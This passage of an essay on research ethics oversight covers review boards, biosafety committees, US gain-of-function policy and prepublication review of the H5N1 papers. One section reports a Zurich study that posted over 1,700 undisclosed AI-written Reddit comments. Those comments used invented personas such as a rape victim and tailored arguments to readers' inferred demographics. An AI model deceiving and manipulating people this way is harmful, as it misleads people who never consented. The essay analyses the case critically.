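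Opponents of the boards can argue that review failed to protect these two volunteers, while defenders can argue that the deaths show how dangerous research is and why boards need more expertise and power. The deaths alone don't show which side is right, because nobody knows how many similar studies boards have stopped or made safer.

Much of what went wrong in Gelsinger's trial happened after approval, so the case supports closer monitoring more than longer review at the start. Roche's death is harder for defenders of review boards to explain away, because a board's job is to check for known dangers before anyone inhales the drug.

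The SUPPORT trial went wrong in a different way. Between 2004 and 2009, researchers at 22 sites assigned premature babies to higher or lower levels of oxygen, both within the medical guidelines of the time. GAO reports that the lower level caused less of an eye disease that can blind, but more babies in that group died. In 2013, OHRP decided that the consent forms approved by the lead university's board had failed to describe these risks. So the board had missed something important in the document that boards spend most of their time correcting. But the trial also led the American Academy of Pediatrics to change its guidelines in favour of higher oxygen, and if a board had blocked it, doctors would not have learned the danger of lower oxygen.

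GAO tested the system more directly by inventing a medical device and asking three independent boards to approve a study of it. In 2009 it reported that one board had done so. The test shows that such a failure is possible, but three boards are far too few to give an error rate.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. In April 2025, its users learned that researchers at the University of Zurich had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there over several months without telling them. Some of the accounts were presented as belonging to a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers used another model to guess the reader's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts.

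A faculty ethics committee had reviewed the project a year earlier. It warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible, and obey the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI comments. But the advice was not binding, and the researchers went ahead. The moderators said the team later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again.

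The outcry came when the researchers told the moderators what they had done. Reddit threatened legal action, the university promised stricter review, and the researchers agreed not to publish. Their draft reported that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human comments did.

The case can support binding review, because the committee noticed the main problems but could not enforce its advice. Researchers may also cite review in their defence, as this team did when it told the moderators that a university board had approved the work. Abandoning the paper was also a loss, since the public has some interest in knowing how easily a machine can persuade people.

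The harm to the users is less clear. Few could show an injury that a court would recognise, but many felt they had been used. People who care only about physical injury will think the committee had little to prevent. Others will think that secretly experimenting on people is wrong in itself, as many thought about the Tuskegee study, though the consequences there were far worse.

### Who gets the blame

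Critics theorize that boards might be too cautious, even when their members are sensible, because the harm from approving a study is easier to see than the harm from delaying one. If a volunteer dies in a study that a board approved, everyone can see the victim and find the board's signature. But patients who might have lived if a board had not delayed a study for three months do not know that the delay affected them.

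Suppose a trial has a 1 in 100 chance of killing a volunteer and a 1 in 10 chance of finding a treatment that will save fifty patients a month. Extra checks would halve the risk to volunteers but delay the trial by a month. On average, the checks would prevent 0.005 deaths among volunteers, and the delay would lead to five more deaths among future patients. A board that expects to be blamed only for volunteers' deaths will still order the checks.

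Patients occasionally speak up about delays. Undark (2024) describes a man named Seliger, who had a quickly spreading cancer and hoped to join one of two specialised trials. He was frustrated that bureaucratic hurdles could delay such trials. But his case does not link a particular board's delay to a particular death, which is why such patients have little influence over boards.

The argument is plausible, but it leaves out the pressures to approve research. Universities want grants, and researchers sit on the boards that judge their colleagues. The share of investigational drug research reviewed by independent boards, which sponsors can hire, rose from 25 percent in 2012 to 48 percent in 2021, according to GAO. Some policymakers worry that these boards will approve studies too easily because they earn more money by doing more reviews.

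Federal punishment is also less likely than it was when OHRP's predecessor was shutting down research at whole institutions. OHRP completed an average of seven inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, and none led it to restrict a board or an institution. The FDA inspected far more boards but required only eight to stop or limit some of their work. Boards may still be afraid because of the earlier shutdowns, but the current risk of punishment is a weak explanation for their caution.

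The incentives may also explain the changes boards ask for better than they explain how often boards refuse studies. Members who want to avoid blame have little reason to reject a study and annoy a colleague. They can ask for another paragraph in the consent form, which makes their review look careful and takes them almost no effort. This explanation fits the Lidz figures quite well.

### Abolishing the boards or improving them

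Schneider draws the most radical conclusion in *The Censor's Hand* (2015), that the review system should be abolished. He argues that research is not especially dangerous and that boards make bad decisions because they work without clear rules, precedents or accountability. He thinks better members and more training would not help because the system's design is at fault.

Whitney is gentler with the boards in *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023). According to a review of the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he blames the lawyers, regulators, politicians and administrators around the boards more than their members, and he wants to repair the system. The same post estimates that the stricter review in place since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands by blocking life-saving studies. Both figures are guesses because so little has been measured,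 and the second depends on how many trials resemble ISIS-2.

The philosopher Alex John London thinks this sort of accounting leaves out much of the purpose of review. In *A Non-Paternalistic Model of Research Ethics and Oversight* (2012), he argues that independent review in advance gives people some assurance that nobody is taking advantage of them, and he rejects the idea that boards exist mainly to protect people from their own bad choices. Research depends on strangers who cannot check a protocol themselves and who have reason to suspect that a company or an ambitious scientist has other interests. Without that assurance, even careful researchers would find it harder to recruit.

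London identifies a real benefit that a count of deaths would miss. But researchers have rarely asked people whether they join studies because they trust the boards. His argument is also stronger for a drug trial than for an opinion poll. Newspapers recruit voters for their polls without a review board, so the political scientist could probably do the same.

Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, defends ethical oversight but wants evidence that it works. Penn LDI's *Evaluating the Quality of Research Ethics Review and Oversight* describes how she and her colleagues analysed ten instruments for measuring the quality of boards. She complains that boards rarely face the scrutiny they apply to researchers. GAO lists tests that could help, such as sending boards mock studies with hidden ethical problems or asking participants whether they felt protected.

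Lynch's position fits the present evidence best. Boards may save lives even though no one has proved it, and abolishing them for drug trials would be very risky. But her approach should worry defenders too, because it allows that some kinds of review may turn out to be worthless. For low-risk interviews, where the charge of censorship is most serious, it seems fair to make the boards' supporters produce the evidence first.

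### Liability, audits and self-exemption

If the government stopped requiring permission for research, injured people could still sue. Liability lets researchers start freely while giving them a reason to be careful, and it works well for injuries that are easy to see and trace. Gelsinger's family sued and obtained a settlement. For decades, the men in Tuskegee could not have sued because they did not know what the researchers were doing to them. No researcher could pay for the damage from a very large disaster.

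Audits after the fact would let inspectors judge what researchers did instead of what they predicted on a form. Inspectors could check a sample of studies for safe storage of names and honest consent, and punish researchers who had failed to provide them. This would suit surveys as well as the fieldwork for which Katz proposed later review. But audits require inspectors, and OHRP had three or four people in its compliance division when GAO reported, while more than 1,600 organisations ran boards that reviewed research supported by HHS. At seven inspections a year, OHRP would need over two centuries to visit each organisation once.

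Letting researchers use a checklist to exempt their own studies, which OHRP already accepts for many interviews, is a smaller change. Some researchers would misclassify their studies, carelessly or deliberately. The Michigan organisers misclassified their project in good faith, and the mistake seems to have hurt no patient, but a researcher who wrongly decided that a leaked list of drug users was harmless could do serious damage.

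A university could reduce that risk by checking a random sample of the completed checklists each month and withdrawing the privilege from anyone who abused it. It could also ask questions that leave little room for interpretation, such as whether the researcher will record names or include anyone under eighteen. The physician's trial would still go to a board, because an audit would come too late for a patient who had taken the wrong dose.

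## Biosafety committees and experiments that endanger outsiders

Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) protect outsiders, such as a laboratory's neighbours, as well as its staff. Someone who thinks adults should be free to join risky trials may still want a committee to review an experiment with a contagious virus.

### How the NIH Guidelines sort experiments

The current version of the NIH Guidelines dates from April 2024. It applies to all work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material at any institution that receives NIH support for such work, whoever funds the particular project. If researchers break the rules, NIH can cut off the institution's funding for this work or require its own approval for every such project.

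A researcher first finds the organism's risk group. Group 1 agents do not make healthy adults ill, while Group 4 agents are likely to cause serious or fatal disease that doctors usually cannot prevent or treat. She then proposes one of four biosafety levels for the laboratory, with the strictest precautions at Level 4. What she plans to do with the organism can raise or lower the level.

The Guidelines also sort experiments by the permission they need. The examples below come partly from Nova Southeastern University's *NIH Guidelines Overview* and Tulane University's *Recombinant DNA Categories*.

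| Section | Who must agree | Example |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | The NIH Director and the IBC, before work starts | Giving a microbe a drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally, if this could make a disease harder to control |
| III-B | NIH's Office of Science Policy and the IBC, before work starts | Work with the genes for extremely potent toxins |
| III-C | The IBC and any other regulator concerned, before work starts | Giving a volunteer an experimental gene therapy |
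| III-D | The IBC, before work starts | Testing a modified microbe on animals at Level 2 or above |
| III-E | Nobody, but the researcher must notify the IBC when work starts | Creating a strain of genetically altered mice that needs only Level 1 |
| III-F | Nobody | Buying genetically altered mice |

The committee checks the researcher's estimate of the risk and decides whether the proposed level is high enough. In August 2026, NIH published a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) states that the committee must also examine the facilities, the procedures, and the staff's training and expertise. The committee needs at least five members, including at least two who represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution.

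That list does not include whether the experiment is worth doing. The Guidelines state that "Risk assessment is ultimately a subjective process", so an IBC has plenty of discretion, but it uses it to judge danger. An IRB must also judge the importance of the knowledge the research may produce.

### A strain of mice and a resistant microbe

Suppose a geneticist wants to create a strain of mice with an altered gene that makes them prone to diabetes, and the mice need only Level 1 precautions. MTSU's *Non-Exempt Experiments Summarized from the NIH Guidelines* (2026) puts such work in Section III-E, so she can notify her committee and start the same day, and the committee reviews her plan afterwards. If she is unsure which section applies, the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) advises her to register the work anyway.

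A microbiologist might want to make a disease-causing bacterium resistant to a drug that doctors use against it, to study how resistance arises. The species is not known to acquire this resistance naturally. If an escape could make the disease harder to control, the proposal falls under Section III-A of the NIH Guidelines, and her local biosafety committee cannot approve it alone. She must send NIH a description of the work, and NIH publishes the proposal for comment. If the NIH Director agrees, NIH sets the containment conditions, but the local committee must also approve the experiment.

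NIH says that its draft would remove red tape for low-risk research, and in some ways it would. The current Guidelines do not let a committee delegate its reviews, while the draft would let one member approve several kinds of low-risk work (NIH, 2026). But the geneticist, who can now start work as soon as she gives notice, would have to wait for that member's approval under the draft.

The microbiologist might have an easier time under the draft. Its list of research that needs NIH's approval does not mention drug resistance, so her local committee might be able to decide alone. But a separate federal policy on gain-of-function research would probably stop her first.

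### From Asilomar to Cambridge

Scientists proposed the first restrictions themselves. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments, including some that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met the following February at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. NIH based its first Guidelines, issued in June 1976, on this approach.

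Until then, the people who wanted to do the experiments had largely decided what risks the public should bear. Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected when Harvard planned a laboratory for moderately hazardous work. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings in the summer of 1976, and the city council called for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and later extended it. The city also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, a panel of residents from outside the field who spent months questioning scientists on both sides.

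The panel recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH Guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council passed an ordinance adopting this recommendation in February. Unlike the Guidelines, the ordinance applied to every laboratory in the city, including those without federal money.

Some scientists had complained that the city was interfering with free inquiry. The panel replied that the value of knowledge does not justify exposing the public to a risk unless informed citizens are willing to accept it. Replacing individual consent with a vote is sensible when the danger stays in Cambridge, but a contagious microbe might reach people in Boston or Brazil, and the council could not consent on their behalf.

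The worst fears of the 1970s did not come true, and NIH loosened the Guidelines repeatedly from 1978 on. As with IRBs, the good record does not show whether the precautions worked or the danger was small to begin with.

### Federal review of gain-of-function research

The gain-of-function research that worries people consists of experiments expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Its supporters hope to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. It became publicly controversial in 2011, after two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals.

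In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing such proposals before funding them. The department's review panel considered only a few projects in its first years, partly because it depended on the funding agency to refer them.

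A broader policy followed in May 2024 and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended dangerous federally funded research. The order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy, but they took more than fourteen months.

The new policy, which the United States Government (2026) dated 20 July, starts from seven outcomes. They include making a biological agent more harmful, helping it to spread or to infect new hosts, making it resistant to useful drugs, and reviving an extinct one. The policy then distinguishes two cases:

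- Research is "dangerous" if it seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving it, and could have significant negative consequences for society. No federal agency may fund it.
- Research is "potentially" dangerous if it could produce one of these outcomes and could have such consequences. An agency may fund it only after a new federal review body has examined it to make sure that it is not dangerous research.

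NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition on such work.

The microbiologist, whose experiment is designed to produce drug resistance, must state in writing whether her proposal meets either definition, and an official at her university must certify the application. If she and the university think the experiment is only potentially dangerous, they write a risk-benefit analysis and a plan for keeping it from becoming dangerous. The federal body should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. If it decides that her resistant bacterium could seriously damage public health, she gets no federal money, even if the experiment is approved under the Guidelines.

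The deadline for agencies to issue guidance is unclear. One passage gives them 120 days and another gives them 180, which means either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and review procedures are in place.

Some members of Congress want a reviewer outside the agencies that fund research. Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters introduced the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board. Agencies would need the board's approval before funding high-risk work, whereas the new federal body only makes recommendations. The bill passed a Senate committee by 11 votes to 2 in July 2025. An earlier version had passed by 8 to 1 but never reached the floor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025). WTFVote's *Risky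 Research Review Act* lists placement on the Senate calendar as the new bill's latest action.

Some people who worry about pandemics dislike the idea. In *A Risky Review of Research*, Koblentz, Gillum and Moritz (2024) concluded that the earlier version's faults outweighed its improvements. They had warned that the original bill would slow the life sciences.

### Whether the charge of censorship carries over

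In articles from 2004 and 2007, Hamburger charges IRBs, but not biosafety committees, with censorship. He accepts that the government may license dangerous conduct. He claims that an IRB's approval is a licence to speak, but it is hard to find anyone who claims the same about a biosafety committee's approval.

Lawyers came closest to making the censorship charge in the 1970s, when recombinant DNA was their leading example in a debate over whether the First Amendment protects scientific inquiry. Richard Delgado and David Millen argued in 1978 that it should. Robertson, who also defended IRBs, agreed but thought the government could regulate dangerous methods. Recent critics of biosafety rules mostly complain about slower science and lost vaccines.

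The charge of censorship would be hard to sustain against an institutional biosafety committee, because a microbiologist needs its permission only to begin the experiment, while a political scientist needs a review board's permission even to talk to the people she is studying. Under the Guidelines, research begins when somebody puts the genetic material into an organism, a cell or a virus. Until then, the microbiologist can design the experiment, lecture about it and publish her theory without asking anyone.

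Hamburger's own test gives a slightly less clear result. He asks whether a rule would still apply if somebody did the same thing for another purpose, and the Guidelines do single out research at institutions that take NIH money. Still, the precautions depend on the organism and the procedure, not on the conclusion the researcher hopes to reach. The separate federal rules on "select agents", a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, should pass his test more easily, because they govern who may possess, use or transfer these agents, whether or not the person is a researcher.

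The gain-of-function policy is more open to attack. Reviewers must count among a project's harmful consequences any "information hazard", meaning knowledge that could help somebody do damage. The plan for a risky project can also include telling journals about a paper before submitting it. The policy is nearly the opposite of the Common Rule, under which IRBs must ignore the long-range effects of applying what a study discovers. The federal body is judging conduct if it turns down the microbiologist because her bacterium might escape, but if it does so because her results might teach a terrorist something, it is judging knowledge, and Hamburger's objection starts to apply.

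The government can reply that it is declining to pay for an experiment, which the funding cases generally allow. It can also reply that the policy does not restrict purely computational work unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved, so a researcher may still design a dangerous organism on a computer.

### What changes when the people at risk have not consented

An institutional review board (IRB) that blocks a trial which well-informed adults want to join has to explain why it knows better than they do. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) does not have this difficulty when it blocks an experiment that endangers outsiders, because a bus passenger who could catch a virus from a laboratory worker has not consented to the risk and cannot opt out of it.

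Outsiders' lack of consent does not by itself justify requiring permission for an experiment. Drivers put pedestrians at risk every day without asking them, and the law relies on general licences, speed limits and lawsuits instead of approving each journey. The case for approving experiments one at a time also depends on how much harm an accident could do, whether anyone could stop it, and how much the danger varies with the details of the plan. That case is much stronger for a contagious pathogen than for the geneticist's diabetic mice.

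Outsiders also stand to gain from the research. Someone who might catch an escaped virus might also need the vaccine that a cancelled experiment would have made possible, and he hasn't consented to that delay either. Review isn't paternalistic when it protects people who never agreed to the risk, but this doesn't settle whether it saves more people than it harms.

### When regulation works better than lawsuits

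The best-known argument for acting in advance comes from the economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He compares a system that makes people pay for the harm they cause with one that tells them beforehand what precautions to take. Four things decide which works better:

1. The people who carry on a risky activity usually know more about it than a regulator does, which favours liability.
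2. They may be unable to pay for all the harm they could cause, which favours regulation.
3. They may escape a lawsuit, for example because nobody can trace the harm to them, which also favours regulation.
4. Liability is usually cheaper to run, because the courts need to act only when something has gone wrong.

The second point matters most for a dangerous pathogen. A hypothetical laboratory has $10 million in assets and could cause $1 billion of damage in an accident. Without extra precautions, the chance of such an accident is 1 in 1,000 a year. Better equipment would cost $200,000 a year and cut the chance to 1 in 10,000.

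Society gains far more from the equipment than the $200,000 it costs, because the equipment lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by 0.0009 and so avoids an average of $900,000 of harm a year. But the laboratory can never lose more than its $10 million, so its own expected saving is 0.0009 times $10 million, or $9,000. A laboratory that cared only about money would not buy the equipment.

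The third point makes the problem worse, because the expected saving would fall to $1,800 if investigators could trace only one outbreak in five to its source. Raising the damages would not help, since the laboratory could not pay more.

Compulsory insurance might help if an insurer were willing to cover the full billion. But an insurer with that much at stake would want to inspect the laboratory and approve its experiments. It would become a private licensor in place of a public one, because a researcher it refused to cover could not start work.

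Scientists care about things other than money, including their own health, so the example exaggerates how careless they would be. Shavell's argument also supports regulation in general, which need not mean case-by-case permission. A fixed rule, enforced by inspectors, could require Level 3 precautions for a certain virus. Requiring permission adds protection when the danger depends on details that nobody foresaw when writing the rule, and when a mistake could spread before an inspector arrived. The Guidelines roughly follow this logic when they require the geneticist to give notice and the microbiologist to get permission.

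### Colleagues as reviewers

Most members of an IBC work for the institution whose experiments they review. The draft policy would bar members from approving a project in which they take part or have a financial interest, although they could still count towards the quorum. This deals with the obvious conflicts but does little about a member who will need the same colleagues' votes for her own project next month, or about a university that wants the grant. If a committee has only two members from outside the institution, the others can easily outvote them.

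The university panels that will review potential gain-of-function work may be even more inward-looking. The policy requires at least five members with expertise in the life sciences and no conflicts of interest, but it only encourages universities to include local residents.

Federal review is one answer to this, although the agencies that fund the research are also setting up the new body. The Paul and Peters bill goes further and would create a separate board. *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting the bill, describes eight specialists whom the president would appoint and the Senate would confirm. Those appointments would make the board more independent of universities but still leave it open to political influence.

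Openness might achieve more with less burden. NIH's draft would require institutions to post their committees' minutes and all incident reports on a public website, with redactions where the rules allow them. Neighbours and journalists could then see whether a committee had ever refused anything. The Common Rule does not give them this access to IRB records.

### Laboratories without federal money

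A company that takes no NIH money does not need an IBC under the Guidelines. Congress considered bills in 1977 that would have brought private laboratories under federal rules but passed none, and the gap remains. The gain-of-function policy acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would take further legislation. Universities with federal life-science funding must report privately funded projects of this kind once a year, while institutions without it are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight. The policy also warns these institutions that failing to do so may count against them if they seek federal money.

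A virus that escapes a laboratory endangers outsiders no matter who funded the research. Grant conditions protect them poorly because they don't cover companies that work without grants. The government has a legal reason to prefer grant conditions for interview research, since a direct law would invite a First Amendment challenge. It has much less need of them for pathogen research. The select agent rules already apply directly to private laboratories, as did the Cambridge ordinance.

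### Vague categories and safe research

Earlier federal policies relied heavily on lists. The 2012 policy, for example, applied to fifteen agents and toxins and seven types of experiment, so a researcher could look up whether her work was covered. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes how the new policy replaces the lists with a judgement about consequences, which means work with any pathogen might be covered.

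An experiment that carries a "substantial risk" of a bad outcome is now ineligible for federal funding, while one that has only the potential for such an outcome goes to review. The policy says that an experiment has this potential if experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* calls the distinction critical and tells institutions to prepare procedures that they can defend. A researcher or a whole institution can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding over a misjudged risk, so many careful researchers will choose another topic.

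The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, objects that the new US policy on gain-of-function research defines several categories broadly and that shutting down research in them would weaken the response to future outbreaks. The experts in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) share this concern. Wain-Hobson, however, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the case-by-case review of grey areas because no list can anticipate everything that biologists will try.

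In the example of the laboratory with $10 million, a broad category might make ten laboratories buy the $200,000 equipment when only one of them runs the real risk. Together they would spend $2 million to prevent $900,000 of expected harm. The rule would pay for itself only if more than two in nine of the laboratories it covers were dangerous. If an accident could do $10 billion of damage, that threshold would fall to one in forty-five.

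A broad category is therefore easier to defend when the risk is a pandemic than when it is a local accident. But this calculation leaves out the value of the safe experiments that nobody runs. If one of them would have led to a vaccine, its value could easily outweigh the cost of the equipment.

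## Review of dangerous findings before publication

An experiment can end safely and still produce a paper that helps someone else repeat it carelessly or turn it into a weapon. A government can keep that paper from readers only by suppressing a text, as the Star Chamber's licensers did. This makes it particularly hard to answer the charge of censorship by saying that the government regulates only conduct.

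### The two H5N1 papers

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. They had probably caught it through direct contact with birds, and it did not spread between people. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin each led an NIH-funded team that produced a form of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta that September, called it "very bad news", and submitted a paper to *Science*. Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

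NIH referred the H5N1 papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government on research that somebody could misuse. The board had no legal authority over publication, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In 2005 it had agreed that journals should publish papers on the 1918 flu virus, which killed about 50 million people. But in December 2011 it unanimously advised the journals to leave out details that would let others reproduce the H5N1 work. The members still wanted the world to know that the virus could become a pandemic threat.

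The advice was not binding, but NIH agreed with it and both journals held the papers back. The journals' editors objected that flu researchers and health officials needed the full details, and nobody had a system for sending the details only to them. Withholding the papers made even limited sharing harder, because American and Dutch export controls applied once open publication was on hold, according to WGBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012). Foreign experts at the board's next meeting could read the new versions only because officials had obtained special licences, and the experts had to return their paper copies.

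In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting recommended full publication. The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts, unpublished data and a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also expected the findings to help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and feared that secrecy would damage cooperation with the countries where the virus was circulating. The minority thought Fouchier's paper could be misused right away. They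 doubted it would do much good soon, because existing surveillance could not spot a fast-spreading flu in time to stop it.

One of the six, Michael Osterholm, complained in a leaked letter that NIH had chosen the agenda and speakers to get the result it wanted. Another, David Relman, told reporters that the issues in the letter were "legitimate and deserving of serious attention", according to CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*. Outsiders cannot easily judge the complaint because some of the evidence was secret. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

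Fouchier argued that redaction would achieve little, because the methods were already in print and terrorists had much easier options. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, replies that a paper which gathers scattered information into one clear account reduces the time and skill its reader needs. But he also cites research by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that using such knowledge depends greatly on how a team is organised and managed, which a paper cannot pass on. Publication may also lead to accidents, if a less careful laboratory follows the paper and lets out a virus that the laboratory in Rotterdam was able to contain.

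### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed his own government's permission. Van der Bruggen (2015) writes in *Gain-of-Function Debate* that the American debate had taken Dutch officials by surprise, and that they saw an export licence as the only instrument available. A 2009 European Union regulation required a licence to send certain "dual-use" items (goods and technology with both civilian and military uses) outside the Union. These items included highly pathogenic bird flu viruses and the technical information needed to produce them. Because *Science* is an American journal, the Dutch government treated sending it the manuscript as an export. Enemark notes that nobody in Europe had ever needed an export permit to submit a paper.

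Sending the H5N1 study abroad without an export licence carried a maximum penalty of six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Fouchier at first refused to apply for a licence. "We might end up in court indeed if they insist on censorship," he said, as quoted in CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. In parliament, the Socialist member Van Gerven moved that the government lift its "publication ban". Henk Bleker, the junior minister responsible, replied that there was no ban, only a document that needed an export licence, according to the record of the Tweede Kamer (2012), the lower house. The Star Chamber could have made the same argument about its 1637 decree, which did not ban a book until a licensor refused it.

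Officials discussed the paper with international experts in The Hague on 23 April 2012. Fouchier applied for the licence under protest, and Bleker granted it on 27 April. The medical centre continued to contest the requirement and went to court after the government rejected its objection.

The regulation exempted "basic scientific research" and information "in the public domain", and Fouchier's lawyer argued that both exemptions covered the paper. On 20 September 2013 the District Court of North Holland, in Haarlem, ruled for the government. It read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation was meant to stop the spread of weapons. The court said that the paper went beyond known methods and that the willingness of *Science* to publish it was a sign that it was new. The judges also held that the work was not basic research, because making the virus airborne was a practical goal, and that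 scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work qualified.

The public-domain exemption is of little use to scientists. Journals look for new findings, and these are rarely in the public domain before publication.

On 18 June 2015, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal annulled the ruling without deciding whether the research was basic. It held that Fouchier had no legal interest in pursuing the case because he had received his licence and suffered no damage. The court concluded that the government should not have considered his objection and that the lower court should not have heard the claim.

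Dutch officials still thought the litigation had vindicated them. In an interview in The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, van der Bruggen said a researcher could bring a new case after a refusal, or go to court before applying. He added that most people assumed the licence requirement still stood.

The U.S. Supreme Court let Alma Lovell challenge an ordinance that required a permit to hand out her tracts, even though she had never applied for one. Fouchier did apply for a licence, and he lost the chance to challenge the rule when he received it. Most researchers who would otherwise face six years in prison will also apply, and if the government usually grants the licences, the courts may never decide whether it can require them.

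The licence also covered a strange selection of papers. Fouchier pointed out in 2013 that the list left out H7N9, another bird flu that was killing people, so his planned work on it was unaffected. He estimated that hundreds of papers a year on the listed pathogens would need permits, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. Van der Bruggen thought that a paper in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, even though it might reach the rest of the world within minutes.

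The American virologist Andrew Pekosz objected that export licences were meant for tangible things. This objection is weaker because the regulation expressly covered technology sent by email. Controlling vials of virus would achieve little if a foreign laboratory could make the same virus from instructions.

Enemark's main criticism is that the government could only refuse the licence or allow full publication. He proposes a third option, a permit to send the complete paper to a list of named researchers and officials. This would suit a finding that only a few dozen people need. But flu surveillance involves health officials in many countries, and a longer list makes a leak more likely. Authors would also get less credit than from a published paper.

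### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the American government sought a court order to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article by Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified papers and pieced the account together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wanted to show that official secrecy kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear arms. The government sued after the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy.

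The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons and lets officials seek an injunction. It argued that the Act applied even to a private citizen who had worked out the design himself. Cabinet secretaries swore that publication would help other countries build the bomb, and the physicist Hans Bethe, who had helped develop it, supported them. Scientists on the magazine's side replied that the essential ideas were already public.

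In *United States v. The Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction that March. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he accepted that it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would also need money, materials and a large industry. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were history, because the government had not shown how they endangered national security, and because no statute had specifically authorised an injunction against them. He saw Morland's article as closer to the troopship sailing dates in *Near*.

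Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe free speech, while wrongly allowing it to publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The comparison is unconvincing because it ignores how likely each mistake was to have those results. A judge who looks only at the worst possible outcome could stop almost any article about nuclear weapons. Warren's view that punishment afterwards would come too late was more convincing, since a court cannot take back a design that a foreign government has already learned.

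The magazine appealed, and the Seventh Circuit heard the case in September. A few days later, a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, with much of the same information. The government dropped its case because there was little left to protect, and *The Progressive* printed the article in its November issue. The appeals court never ruled on whether the injunction was lawful, so Warren's decision is weak authority for another injunction.

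### Four ways to hold back a text

Governments used advice and an export licence requirement to restrain publication of the H5N1 papers, and an injunction to restrain Morland's article. Publication can also be restrained by a condition on a grant. These methods differ in how much they require of the author and of the government.

| | Who must act first | Who has to prove the case | What happens if the answer is no |
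|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The government asks its advisers to read the paper | Nobody in law, but the advisers must persuade the author and the journal | The author may still publish, at some risk to his relations with the agency that funds him |
| Funding condition | The researcher accepts the terms before receiving the money | Usually the researcher, who must satisfy the agency | The researcher loses the grant, or gives up the work or the paper to keep it |
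| Export licence | The author applies before sending the paper abroad | The author must show that an exemption applies, or the government decides whether the risks are acceptable | The author may not send the paper, and faces prison or a fine if he does |
| Injunction | The government sues | The government must overcome a heavy presumption | The publisher must stay silent until a court lifts the order, or be in contempt |

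Advice is the mildest of the four, but it still delayed the H5N1 papers by several months. The government that gave the advice also funded both laboratories. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that "advised" book distributors which titles were objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. NSABB made no such threat, and both editors openly disagreed with it, so its advice was much easier to defend than the commission's.

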